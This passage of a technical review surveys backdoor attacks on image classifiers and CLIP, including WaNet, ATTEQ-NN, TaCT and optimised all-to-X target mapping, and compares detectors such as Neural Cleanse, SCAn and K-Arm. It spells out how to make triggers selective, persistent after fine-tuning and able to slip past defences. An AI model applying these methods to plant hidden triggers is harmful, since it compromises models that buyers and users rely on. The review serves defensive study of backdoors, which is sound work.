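A LIRA attacker must control the whole training run, including the model's weights at each step. The attacker then hands over the finished classifier and keeps the generator, which they need to add triggers later. Doan and colleagues started both attacks at their highest learning rate and lowered it in steps, so learning-rate warm-up played no part in the results.

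### A trigger warm-up with an ablation

In *BadCLIP*, Bai, Gao and colleagues (2023) attacked CLIP, a model that classifies a picture by comparing it with a short text prompt for each class. They left CLIP's own weights unchanged and trained a faint trigger together with a small network that produces part of the prompts. They also ran an ablation, removing the trigger's warm-up phase to measure its contribution.

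Training the prompt network and the trigger together from scratch gave poor results, so Bai and colleagues added a warm-up. The trigger trains first while the prompt network stays at its random starting weights, and then both train together. The warm-up raised clean accuracy by about 2 percentage points and the attack success rate (ASR) by only about 0.2. The ASR had little room to rise, since the full attack averaged 99.5% over 11 datasets. The attacker is a dishonest provider of prompt training who knows CLIP's weights and has 16 images per class.

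### WaNet: training on mismatched triggers

WaNet trains the model in a single stage on a mix of clean images with their true labels, images with the attacker's warp and the target label, and images with a deliberately mismatched warp and their true labels.

Warping an image leaves small traces in its pixels, and Nguyen and Tran found that a network trained without mismatched images responded to these traces instead of the warp itself. Mismatched images keep their true labels and presumably contain similar traces, so the traces no longer predict the target class and the network has to learn the particular warp.

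On CIFAR-10, the full method had a clean accuracy of 94.2% and an ASR of 99.6%. The network also correctly classified 93.6% of images with a mismatched warp, so the backdoor was highly selective. Eight networks with eight random warps had an average ASR of 99.4% and varied little, so the result didn't depend on a lucky choice of warp. When Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 triggered images on a screen and photographed them with a phone, the ASR was still 96%.

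WaNet's ablation is more informative than LIRA's experiments because it removes only the mismatched images and keeps the warp the same. Without those images, clean accuracy and ASR were similar, but the backdoor was easier to detect. So the mismatched images changed what the network learned without making the attack succeed more often. Nguyen and Tran do not report how often a network trained without them responds to the wrong warp, so it is unknown how much they improve selectivity.

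Nguyen and Tran assume that the attacker has total control over training. However, the method changes only the images and labels and needs no special loss function or training order, so an attacker without that control might also be able to use it.

### ATTEQ-NN: alternating poisoned and clean rounds

*ATTEQ-NN* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2022) starts from a clean, fully trained classifier. A separate network estimates which pixels matter most for recognising the target class, and the trigger occupies those pixels. Each round of the attack first adjusts the trigger's pixel values to strongly activate a chosen neuron in the current model, with a penalty for visible changes, and then retrains the model. Even-numbered rounds use clean and poisoned images for retraining, and odd-numbered rounds use only clean images. The attacker is a model vendor who controls the whole process.

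Gong and colleagues added these components one at a time, using fully opaque triggers. The table gives their results for a 9-pixel trigger on CIFAR-10 and a 64-pixel trigger on larger photographs of flowers:

| Version of the attack | CIFAR-10: ASR | CIFAR-10: clean accuracy | Flowers: ASR | Flowers: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square trigger in a corner | 91.0% | 87.6% | 46.5% | 94.5% |
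| Trigger on the most important pixels | 97.7% | 88.4% | 69.0% | 94.5% |
| Trigger and model also updated in turn | 99.6% | 89.1% | 74.5% | 94.0% |
| Clean-only rounds also added | 99.6% | 90.2% | 98.5% | 97.0% |

Gong and colleagues conclude that the clean-only rounds mainly improve clean accuracy and sometimes lower ASR slightly. Their full results, across six datasets with four trigger sizes each, support the conclusion about clean accuracy, which rose in 21 of the 24 comparisons and never fell, with an average gain of 0.9 percentage points. But the effect on ASR was often more favourable than they suggest. On the two datasets of larger images, the clean-only rounds raised ASR in all eight comparisons, by 0.7 to 24 points. On the other four datasets, ASR rose in some comparisons and fell in others, mostly by small amounts.

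This is the most direct evidence that staging can strengthen a backdoor, but it has two weaknesses. Clean-only rounds reduce the overall share of poisoned images in training, so the gain in clean accuracy may come from less poison rather than from the alternation. A fair control would spread the same number of poisoned images evenly over all rounds. The trigger also differs between versions, because the attack keeps adjusting it to the current model, so some of the gain in ASR may come from a better trigger.

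ATTEQ-NN's backdoors were unusually persistent. Gong and colleagues fine-tuned every layer of the backdoored models for 50 epochs on clean images amounting to 10% of the original training set. They did the same with RobNet, their own earlier attack, which also fits its trigger to the model:

| Dataset | RobNet: ASR before / after | ATTEQ-NN: ASR before / after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.6% / 25.4% | 99.9% / 99.8% |
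| GTSRB | 93.7% / 5.2% | 99.5% / 92.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.4% / 87.1% | 99.7% / 99.6% |
| Imagenette | 92.9% / 33.3% | 97.6% / 97.0% |
| Flowers, small images | 94.5% / 66.5% | 94.5% / 91.5% |
| Flowers, large images | 76.5% / 9.5% | 100% / 99.5% |

The paper's abstract gives the ASR after fine-tuning as more than 92.5%, but it was slightly lower on two of the six datasets. The claim that fine-tuning made all the older attacks ineffective is also too strong, since RobNet kept an ASR of 87% on CIFAR-100. Even so, ATTEQ-NN survived fine-tuning much better on most datasets, and a higher initial ASR can't fully explain this. On small flower images, both attacks began at 94.5%, and ATTEQ-NN lost 3 points while RobNet lost 28.

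Gong and colleagues attribute the persistence to the clean-only rounds, which they think keep the backdoored model close to a clean one. This is plausible, because these rounds resemble a defender's later fine-tuning, and the attack readjusts the trigger after each one. But they tested fine-tuning only on the complete attack, so the persistence could equally come from the choice of pixels or the repeated adjustment of the trigger. They did remove the clean-only rounds in one detection test, and the backdoor became easier to detect.

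### The energy backdoor: a temporary extra class

Staged training can also produce a backdoor that leaves the model's answers correct but makes it use more electricity, as in *Energy Backdoor Attack to Deep Neural Networks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025). Some chips save energy by skipping calculations that involve zeros, and many neurons in an image classifier output zero for any given picture. When the trigger is present, more neurons in the backdoored network output nonzero values, so the chip can skip fewer calculations.

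The network must treat triggered images differently while still giving them their true labels. In the first phase, the attacker adds an extra class to the classifier and labels all triggered images with it, which teaches the network to tell them apart from clean ones. In the second phase, the attacker removes the extra class, restores the true labels and fine-tunes the network. In both phases, the loss rewards high activity on triggered images and low activity on clean ones. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues considered using a loss term to push the two kinds of image apart instead of adding a class, but it might have pushed triggered images towards a wrong class.

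The trigger raised energy use only slightly. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues measured energy use as a percentage of what a chip without the zero-skipping feature would need. A ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 used 86.3% on clean images and 87.3% on triggered ones. Across two networks and two datasets, the trigger added 0.9 to 1.2 percentage points.

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.2 points. On Tiny-ImageNet it lowered clean accuracy by between 3 and 5 points, and the backdoored networks used more energy than clean networks even without the trigger. A buyer who compared them with a clean model might well notice the difference.

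The attacker must control the training run, including the labels, the loss function and the number of output classes. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues did not test the attack without the first phase, so it is unclear whether the temporary class helps. Such a test would have been easy to interpret because they used a standard trigger from earlier work, which rules out a better trigger as a competing explanation.

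### Clean training first, or poison from the start?

A controlled test of clean warm-up would train two classifiers on the same poisoned examples for the same number of updates. One would be trained on them from the start, and the other only after a stage of clean data. There seems to be no such published test for image classifiers.

The question matters even when the attacker does not control training, because many owners train a model once and update it later with new data. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) considers an attacker who can poison the data only once, either in the initial training set or in a later update. If the attacker poisons an update, the victim's earlier training on clean data serves as the warm-up.

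The closest experiments gave conflicting results. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) studied image-generation models. Fine-tuning a clean model on poisoned data for 50 epochs gave better ordinary images than poisoned training from scratch for 400 epochs, and the backdoor worked about equally well. Abad and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion for image classifiers. Both comparisons changed other things besides when the poisoned data was introduced.

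An attack's success can also depend on the data used in the clean stage. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020) re-examined three poisoning attacks that start from a pretrained network. The original tests of these attacks used overlapping data for pretraining and fine-tuning. One used all of CIFAR-10 for both, which is equivalent to letting the attacker alter the training set only for the last few epochs. When the networks were instead pretrained on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, two of the three attacks did worse. An attack that works after clean warm-up on the victim's own data may therefore be less effective on a model pretrained on different data.

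Late poisoning may help a backdoor last. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) studied word prediction in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model by sending in updates. Backdoors added in the earliest rounds soon disappeared, while those added after about 90% of training tended to last a long time. The paper's explanation is that early updates from honest participants are large and point in similar directions, so they overwrite the backdoor, whereas later ones mostly cancel out. This result concerns how long a backdoor lasts after poisoning stops, not how easily the model learns it. In language models, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that attacks succeeded most when poisoned examples were spread evenly through fine-tuning.

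The order of training examples can create a backdoor without any poisoned examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), the attacker controls only which unaltered images go into each batch, and picks combinations whose effect on the weights imitates that of images containing the trigger. For one type of trigger, this worked about as well as adding poisoned examples when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. A defender who inspects every image and label would find nothing wrong, so an audit of outsourced training has to cover the order of the data as well as its content.

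## Restricting the trigger to chosen source classes

In an all-to-one attack, the trigger alone determines the network's answer. In a source-specific attack, the trigger works only on images whose true class is one the attacker chose, so the network must combine the presence of the trigger with the image's true class. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a face-recognition system that mistakes a crooked administrator for the chief executive when the administrator wears the trigger, but still recognises anyone else who wears it.

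Attackers have several reasons to restrict a trigger to chosen source classes. A selective backdoor is less likely to be discovered by accident, for instance when a stranger happens to wear glasses like those used as the trigger. A visible trigger also has to suit the images it appears in. Xiang, Miller and colleagues (2020) note in *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* that a bird in the sky is a poor trigger for underwater scenes. Finally, many detectors search for a trigger that works on every class, so they may miss a selective one.

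The misfire rate measures how selective such a backdoor is. It is the share of triggered images from non-source classes that the network assigns to the target class.

### Collateral damage

The simplest way to attempt a source-specific attack is to poison images from only one source class. The resulting backdoor is usually not very selective, because the training set contains no triggered images with their true labels, so the network can fit every example by treating the trigger alone as a sign of the target class.

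Tang and colleagues measured this on GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic sign. They pasted a small box onto 200 images from one class, 0.5% of the training set, and relabelled them. The ASR was 99.6%, but the network also assigned 54.6% of triggered images from across the dataset to the target class. With 2,000 poisoned images, that share was 67.1% when the images all came from one class and 95.8% when they came from ten. When the researchers added the trigger to random images that belonged to none of the classes, the networks assigned at least 98.7% of them to the target class, so the trigger could work without any features of the source class.

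Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, called this effect collateral damage. They added 1,000 automobile images containing the trigger, relabelled as trucks, to the CIFAR-10 training set. They trained 25 classifiers with a trigger that changed four pixels and another 25 with a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image. The average ASR was 97.8% and 97.4% respectively. When they added the trigger to test images from the eight remaining classes, many of the classifiers also labelled a large share of the images from some classes as trucks. In the worst cases, the misfire rate for a class was above 88%.

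Xiang and colleagues attribute the damage to similarities between those classes and the source class. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020) later suggested in *L-RED* that the network may learn the trigger independently of the source class. Both explanations are probably partly right. In ten *L-RED* classifiers with planes as the source class and cars as the target, collateral damage was greatest for birds and ships. Photographs of planes, birds and ships often have sky or water in the background, which would explain the uneven damage. *L-RED* counts misfires as collateral damage only if they are significantly more common than the network's ordinary confusion between the two classes.

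### Teaching selectivity with correctly labelled images

To make the trigger selective, an attacker can add it to images from other classes and leave their labels correct. Tang and colleagues call these cover images. They add a third term to the training loss:

L(θ) = Σ<sub>clean</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(x), y) + Σ<sub>source</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(T(x)), t) + Σ<sub>cover</sub> ℓ(f<sub>θ</sub>(T(x)), y)

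Without the last term, misfires add nothing to the loss. With it, the network has to use both the trigger and the content of the image. Cover images train the network to ignore the correct trigger when it appears on classes outside the chosen source classes. WaNet's mismatched images work in a similar way, but they train the network to ignore incorrect triggers.

Tang and colleagues' targeted contamination attack (TaCT) requires control over only part of the training data. On GTSRB, they relabelled triggered images from one source class, amounting to 2% of the training set, and varied the number of cover images:

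| Cover images, share of training set | ASR | Misfire rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.0% | 12.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.2% | 96.9% | 8.5% | 96.0% |
| 0.4% | 98.0% | 6.0% | 96.3% |
| 0.6% | 97.0% | 4.8% | 96.6% |
| 1.0% | 98.0% | 4.7% | 96.5% |

About 40 cover images were enough to reduce the misfire rate to 12%. In the earlier experiment, with one source class and a similar number of relabelled images, the trigger had changed the classification of about 60% of all images. Increasing the share of cover images beyond 0.6% made no further difference. Cover images lowered the ASR only slightly, from above 99% to between 96% and 98%. Clean accuracy was about the same as that of a network without a backdoor (96.4%).

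Cover images can add more poisoning on other datasets. For their CIFAR-10 detection tests, Tang and colleagues used 1,000 relabelled images and 1,500 cover images, for a total poisoning rate of about 5%.

Other experiments found a larger drop in ASR. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) studied face recognition with one person as the source class, and found that adding cover images reduced misfires but also gradually lowered the ASR. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *CASSOCK*, likewise found that an existing source-specific attack had a low ASR when its misfire rate was low. They improved the trade-off by making the trigger fainter on the relabelled images than on the cover images. Two versions of their attack had an ASR above 95% and a misfire rate below 2.5%. Their result fits Lin and colleagues' finding that networks trained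 on faint triggers also respond to stronger ones.

The trade-off remains difficult on harder tasks. *T-Backdoor* (2026) tested three triggers on CIFAR10-DVS, a version of CIFAR-10 recorded with an event camera, which registers changes in brightness. With three source classes, the ASR was 79% to 84% and the misfire rate was 27% to 41%. The networks correctly classified only 50% to 54% of ordinary images from the source classes. A network that often fails to recognise the source class can't reliably restrict the trigger to it. This may explain why the same approach works so much better on traffic signs.

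### One, three or nine source classes

An attacker who wants more source classes doesn't necessarily need more poisoned images. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, compared one, three and nine source classes on CIFAR-10, using six faint triggers and two networks of different widths. They poisoned 500, 200 and 60 images per source class, for totals of 500, 600 and 540. The *L-RED* experiments made the same comparison with two triggers and ten classifiers per setting, and also kept the total number of poisoned images roughly constant. The first two rows of this table are averages over the six triggers:

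| Experiment | ASR, one source class | ASR, three source classes | ASR, nine source classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reverse Engineering*, wide network | 95.8% | 98.5% | 96.0% |
| *Reverse Engineering*, narrow network | 95.5% | 96.3% | 94.4% |
| *L-RED*, faint whole-image pattern | 92.1% | 94.1% | 96.6% |
| *L-RED*, four-pixel square | 93.1% | 91.1% | 91.9% |

The number of source classes had no consistent effect on ASR, and the choice of trigger mattered more. In *Reverse Engineering*, the ASR of one trigger stayed between 98.8% and 99.5% in all six settings, while that of another ranged from 86.1% to 94.2%. Neither study used cover images, so the backdoors with one or three source classes probably also responded to the trigger in images from other classes.

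### Which defences a source-specific backdoor defeats

Some detectors assume that a trigger works on inputs from every class. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for a small change that makes the model classify images from all other classes as a single class. *L-RED*, by Xiang and colleagues, tested a detector that makes this assumption. The detector found all 20 backdoors with nine source classes, 13 of the 20 with three, and 4 of the 20 with one.

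Other detectors assume that triggered inputs form a distinct cluster in the network's internal representations, which tends to be true when the trigger dominates the representation. Under TaCT, the network also uses features of the source class, and Tang and colleagues found that the representations of triggered images overlapped with those of ordinary images of the target class.

They tested four detectors on GTSRB, setting each one's threshold so that it caught 95% of the attacks. The table shows how often the detectors then raised false alarms:

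| Detector | What it looks for | False alarms, ordinary backdoor | False alarms, TaCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | A small change that moves every class | 9.4% | 95.3% |
| Activation Clustering | A separate group of images within a class | 0% | 77.5% |
| STRIP | An answer that survives blending with other images | 1.8% | 75.4% |
| SentiNet | A region that changes the answer when pasted onto other images | 0.1% | 82.6% |

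At its usual threshold, Neural Cleanse flagged the target class in only 89 of 1,376 networks, or 6.5%. It also flagged 5.4% of the other classes, so it did hardly better than chance.

Activation Clustering and STRIP did better on CIFAR-10, each with a false-alarm rate of about 21% under TaCT. Tang and colleagues explain that STRIP blends each input with randomly chosen images, which are more likely to come from the source class when there are only ten classes. But when they gave STRIP images from the source class on GTSRB, its false-alarm rate was still 54%.

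### Searching over pairs of classes

A defender can drop the assumption that the trigger works on every class and search each pair of classes separately. For source class s and target class t, the method in *Detection of Backdoors* looks for the smallest change v that moves at least a share π of the clean images from s to t:

minimise ‖v‖ subject to (1/|D<sub>s</sub>|) Σ<sub>x∈D<sub>s</sub></sub> 1[f(x + v) = t] ≥ π

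Here D<sub>s</sub> is the defender's set of clean images from class s, and the indicator 1[·] is 1 when the bracketed condition is true and 0 otherwise. The detector raises an alarm if the change for one pair is abnormally small compared with the changes for the other pairs.

With π = 0.8, Xiang and colleagues detected 92% of the single-source backdoors for each of their two triggers and identified the correct pair of classes, with no false alarms on 25 clean networks. Neural Cleanse, at its default settings, detected 36% of the four-pixel backdoors and 16% of the chessboard ones. For the chessboard trigger, the pair search always found the right target class, and its only errors were naming a source class with severe collateral damage.

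A network with N classes has N(N − 1) pairs, or 90 for CIFAR-10. Each search uses images from only one class, so the total computation need not be greater than for Neural Cleanse. In these tests the pair search took 698 seconds per network on average, compared with 912 for Neural Cleanse.

Computing time becomes a serious problem when there are more classes. CIFAR-100 has 9,900 class pairs, and *L-RED* puts a search of them at several days. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class network in 15 hours. Pair search also needs enough clean images from every class. With eight per class, it found only 29 of the 60 backdoors in the *L-RED* tests.

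*L-RED* needs fewer clean images and less computation because it runs one search per target class, using images from all the other classes. During the search, it gives more weight to classes whose images the current change moves into the target class, so the likely source classes gradually dominate. With eight clean images per class, it found all 60 backdoors and raised no false alarms on ten clean networks. With two per class, it found 56 and raised one false alarm. On CIFAR-100 it took less than three hours.

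Shen and colleagues instead keep the pairs but spend less time on unpromising ones. Their K-Arm method searches every candidate briefly, then concentrates on those whose triggers are small and shrinking quickly. It keeps choosing partly at random, so it can still find a backdoor that looks unpromising at first. According to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), this cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two earlier detectors.

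Searching pairs can also raise false alarms when two classes are naturally similar. Adding a dog's nose to a picture of a cat may make a clean network classify it as a dog. K-Arm therefore searches in both directions. Between similar classes, a small change usually works both ways, but a backdoor from s to t rarely makes it easy to get images of t classified as s.

The tests in *Detection of Backdoors* and *L-RED* did not include cover images. Wang and colleagues tested a source-specific attack that used them and found that Neural Cleanse, extended to pairs of classes, could detect it. However, their own stronger attacks largely evaded the defences they tested.

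### Modelling variation within a class

The detector that Tang and colleagues published with TaCT, called SCAn, avoids pairs altogether. It treats the network's representation r of an image as the sum of two parts:

r = μ<sub>t</sub> + ε

Here μ<sub>t</sub> is the identity shared by images of class t, and ε is variation such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes that this variation has the same distribution in every class, and estimates that distribution from a small set of clean images. It then tests whether each class in the training set fits one identity or a mixture of two. A poisoned target class should contain two identities, one for its own images and one for the relabelled images. SCAn can use its estimate of normal variation to separate these groups even when ordinary clustering cannot.

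On GTSRB, SCAn caught 95% of TaCT attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.15%, and on CIFAR-10 it had no false alarms at that detection rate. It tests each class once, so the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of classes rather than the number of pairs of classes. In one test, clean images amounting to 0.3% of the dataset were enough.

SCAn needs triggered images, however, so a buyer who receives only a finished network can't use it to check for a backdoor before deployment. SCAn can screen inputs during use, but Tang and colleagues estimate that it becomes reliable only after processing about 50 triggered images.

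## Choosing one target class or several

An attacker also has to choose whether to send all triggered images to one target class or spread them over several. Suppose a classifier has K classes, numbered from 0 to K − 1. Let G(y) be the class the attacker wants for a triggered image whose true class is y, and let X be the number of different target classes.

| Attack | Rule | Number of target classes |
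|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | G(y) = t for every class y | X = 1 |
| All-to-X | Each group of source classes has its own target | X between 2 and K |
| All-to-all | Usually G(y) = (y + 1) mod K | X = K |

Each class maps to the next one, and the "mod K" sends the last class back to class 0. On CIFAR-10, the backdoored model classifies triggered aeroplanes as cars, cars as birds and, for the last class, trucks as aeroplanes.

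All of these attacks use a single trigger. When an attack has more than one target, a triggered image counts towards the ASR only if the network assigns it to the target for the image's true class. Clean accuracy therefore limits the ASR of an all-to-all attack, as in LIRA's results on Tiny-ImageNet.

### Are some targets easier than others?

For dirty-label patch attacks, it seems to matter little which single class is the target. The BadNets digit backdoors worked for all 90 pairs of source and target classes. Clean-label attacks depend more on the target, and the plain version that Turner and colleagues tried had a success rate above 50% for only one class.

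Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, compared five targets in a clean-label attack whose trigger looks like a reflection in a window. They used 13 classes of German traffic signs, on which a clean network had an accuracy of 87.4%:

| Target class | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.7% | 86.3% |
| 1 | 88.0% | 81.8% |
| 2 | 89.7% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 90.8% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 91.8% | 81.3% |

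Across target classes, the attack success rate (ASR) varied by less than 4 percentage points and clean accuracy by 5. Liu and colleagues use class 0, the target that lowers clean accuracy least, in all their main experiments. They report that the attack lowers clean accuracy by less than 3 points, but with class 1 or class 4 the drop was about 6 points. They report no repeated runs, so chance may explain some of the variation.

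In *IU*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) found bigger differences in a much larger comparison. They planted 1,000 triggers in one network, one for each class of ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The ASR was at least 95% for 643 targets but below 50% for 45. Since every target had its own trigger, some of these differences may come from the triggers rather than the classes.

The target seems to make little difference to some detectors. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) describes a detector for models that learn from images paired with captions. After a change of target from "banana" to "volcano", its AUROC was still between 0.993 and 0.999 for six attacks. (AUROC measures how well a score separates two groups: 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.)

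### What extra targets cost the attacker

In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how the ASR changes with the number of target classes. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 images, with a small white square as the trigger. For ten targets they used the usual all-to-all rule, and for two, five and eight they assigned targets at random.

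At a poisoning rate of 0.2% (100 images), the attack success rate was 87.8% with one target class, 50.7% with five and 43.8% with ten. With one target, all 100 images train the network to give the same response, whereas ten targets leave only about ten images for each response and also require the network to tell the source classes apart.

Poisoning more images closed most of the gap. At a 5% poisoning rate, the ASR was 97.4% with one target, 89.2% with two and 86.7% with ten. A comparable network had a clean accuracy of 91.7%, so the ten-target attack was already close to its ceiling.

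Adding more poisoned data does not always strengthen a backdoor. *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports an all-to-all attack on spiking networks, in which neurons communicate by brief pulses. The attack's average ASR was 63.9%, and doubling the poisoning rate cut this to 11.8%. Another trigger worked in all-to-one attacks but had an ASR of zero in the all-to-all setting.

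### Choosing which classes go where

Wang and colleagues suspected that random and next-class assignments were part of the problem. Their method first groups similar source classes, so that the network needs only a simple boundary between groups. It then gives each group a distant target, so that the features of the source and target classes interfere less.

The attacker trains a surrogate model on the original dataset and uses it to turn each image into a list of numbers, its features. The average features of a class give its position:

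P<sub>i</sub> = (1/|𝒳<sup>i</sup>|) Σ<sub>x∈𝒳<sup>i</sup></sub> f<sub>s</sub>(x)

Here 𝒳<sup>i</sup> is the set of images in class i, and f<sub>s</sub>(x) is the surrogate's feature list for image x. The distance between classes i and j is the straight-line distance between their positions, d<sub>i,j</sub> = ‖P<sub>i</sub> − P<sub>j</sub>‖<sub>2</sub>. K-means clustering then sorts the class positions into X groups of neighbours.

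The second step chooses a different target for each group C, so as to make the total distance as large as possible:

argmax<sub>G</sub> Σ<sub>C</sub> Σ<sub>j∈C</sub> d<sub>j,G(C)</sub>

Assigning each group of classes its own target class is a maximum-weight matching problem. The weight of each group-target pair is the sum of the distances from the group's classes to that target, and the Hungarian algorithm efficiently finds the set of pairs with the largest total weight. Matching is necessary because two groups may be farthest from the same class, and only one of them can have it as its target.

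Suppose there are four classes on a line: cat at 0, dog at 1, car at 6 and truck at 7. With X = 2, k-means puts cat with dog and car with truck. The weights are:

| Group | Target: cat | Target: dog | Target: car | Target: truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 1 | 1 | 11 | 13 |
| Car and truck | 13 | 11 | 1 | 1 |

The best choice sends cats and dogs to "truck" (7 + 6 = 13) and cars and trucks to "cat" (6 + 7 = 13), for a total of 26. A poor assignment might send cats and cars to "dog" (1 + 5 = 6) and dogs and trucks to "cat" (1 + 7 = 8), for a total of 14. Even with the best targets, these mixed groups can total only 16.

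On CIFAR-10 with ten targets, the method found five exchanges: aeroplane with dog, car with deer, bird with truck, cat with ship, and frog with horse. Four of these swap an animal with a vehicle. The fifth swaps two animals because CIFAR-10 has six animal classes and only four vehicle classes.

Wang and colleagues argue that attacks with several targets are harder to notice because they resemble natural errors, but their method favours the least natural errors available, which an ordinary network does not often make. The attacker also cannot choose the targets under this method. Wang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could fix the target assignments that matter and optimise the rest, but they leave this for future work.

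### How much the better assignment helps

Wang and colleagues compared their method with the usual assignments at poisoning rates of up to 1% on CIFAR-10 and up to 5% on the other two datasets. These are the average gains in ASR, in percentage points:

| Dataset | Few targets | About half the classes | All-to-all | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.2 (X = 2) | 9.2 (X = 5) | 5.8 (X = 10) | 6.7 |
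| CIFAR-100 | 25.8 (X = 10) | 17.5 (X = 50) | 5.7 (X = 100) | 16.4 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 22.0 (X = 20) | 14.0 (X = 100) | 6.4 (X = 200) | 14.1 |

The Tiny-ImageNet averages leave out the lowest poisoning rate, 0.5%, at which neither version of the attack worked. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of a clean network's.

The gains were largest with many classes and few targets, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from grouping. An ablation in the extended version of their paper (2025) supports this. On CIFAR-100 with 20 targets, replacing the groups with random ones lowered the ASR by 24 points, while replacing the targets with random ones lowered it by less than 1. With 100 targets, each class is its own group, so grouping has no effect, and random targets lowered the ASR by 7 points.

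The extended version also tests the two ideas separately. Across 200 random two-target assignments on CIFAR-10, ASR correlated with how well the groups kept similar classes together (0.51), which accounts for about a quarter of the variation in ASR. For all-to-all attacks, the correlation between ASR and distance to the target was 0.42, which the researchers describe as not statistically significant. The evidence for choosing distant targets is therefore weaker than for grouping similar classes.

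The attacker needs enough of the training set to train a surrogate network and estimate the class positions, but doesn't need to know the victim's network. On CIFAR-10 with five target classes, surrogates whose design and optimiser differed from the victim's gave an ASR within about 3 percentage points of that from a matching surrogate.

The type of trigger matters too. Patches reached an ASR of about 90% with five targets, but patterns blended over the whole image stayed below 80%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the blended pattern obscuring the object, which the network has to recognise in order to choose the right target. (Their text gives the poisoning rate as 0.1%, but 1% fits their other results better.)

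### Six defences against one to ten targets

Attacks with several targets are of interest mainly because many defences assume there is only one. Wang and colleagues tested six defences on CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate, with random or next-class assignments and not their optimised ones. Each entry is the ASR after the defence, as the mean and standard deviation of five runs:

| Defence | X = 1 | X = 2 | X = 5 | X = 8 | X = 10 |
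|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4 ± 0.1 | 89.2 ± 1.5 | 87.6 ± 1.2 | 87.4 ± 0.6 | 86.7 ± 0.5 |
| ABL | 2.0 ± 1.4 | 86.0 ± 4.1 | 78.4 ± 5.3 | 81.2 ± 3.0 | 79.0 ± 3.7 |
| V&B | 0.7 ± 0.6 | 4.6 ± 5.7 | 58.9 ± 13.2 | 85.7 ± 6.0 | 85.4 ± 1.5 |
| IBD-PSC | 0.6 ± 0.6 | 5.9 ± 8.6 | 43.0 ± 35.6 | 51.6 ± 34.0 | 72.5 ± 9.1 |
| SCALE-UP | 12.1 ± 10.2 | 46.6 ± 12.0 | 53.9 ± 12.0 | 68.8 ± 4.2 | 73.3 ± 4.6 |
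| Neural Cleanse | 6.0 ± 9.2 | 90.3 ± 0.6 | 86.0 ± 2.2 | 87.8 ± 0.5 | 86.4 ± 1.5 |
| Fine-pruning | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 79.3 ± 17.6 | 71.5 ± 18.5 | 47.1 ± 40.4 | 5.8 ± 10.1 |

With one target, every defence reduced the average ASR to about 12% or less. With several targets, only 3 of the 24 averages were below 20%, and 14 were above 70%. The standard deviation was 36 points for IBD-PSC with five targets and 40 points for fine-pruning with eight, so these defences probably worked in some runs and failed in others.

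Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) looks for training examples that the network learns unusually fast and then makes it unlearn them. The Victim and the Beneficiary (V&B), which uses a poisoned model to help train a clean one, relies on the same difference in speed. In the extended version's training curves, the loss on poisoned examples fell quickly only when there was one target class. With ten, it was higher than the loss on clean examples. Even so, V&B worked with two targets.

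IBD-PSC amplifies some of the network's internal parameters, and SCALE-UP amplifies the pixel values of the input. Both flag images whose predicted class stays the same after amplification, on the assumption that the network has overfitted to the trigger. When an attack has several target classes, the prediction also depends on the object in the image, and amplification disturbs that part of the decision. When Wang and colleagues amplified the parameters, predictions on triggered images were stable only in the one-target attack.

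Neural Cleanse raises an alarm if an unusually small change to the inputs makes the model assign every other class to one target class. With several targets, no target has such a change. The changes were similar in size for all ten classes, so Neural Cleanse found no outlier and left the attack success rate (ASR) almost unchanged.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor and not the main task. Wang and colleagues argue that it fails with several targets because the backdoor relies on the same neurons that recognise ordinary classes. This explanation fits the results for two and five targets but not those for ten, where fine-pruning cut the ASR to 5.8%, and they don't explain the exception. The table doesn't include clean accuracy, so we can't tell whether pruning removed the backdoor or made the network worse at recognising the source classes.

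The defences' settings may also have contributed to the failures. ABL, IBD-PSC and SCALE-UP each selected 500 images for unlearning, or 1% of the training set, when 2,500 were poisoned. Unlearning 500 images may be enough to break a link between the trigger and one target, but not ten separate links.

Results at lower poisoning rates are consistent with this. At 0.2%, where ABL's 500 images could include all 100 poisoned ones, ABL reduced the ASR to below 4% for every number of targets tested, from two to ten. At 0.6%, the ASR after ABL was between 44% and 69% with the usual assignments. But a backdoor planted with only 100 images is also weaker before unlearning, so it may have been easier to remove.

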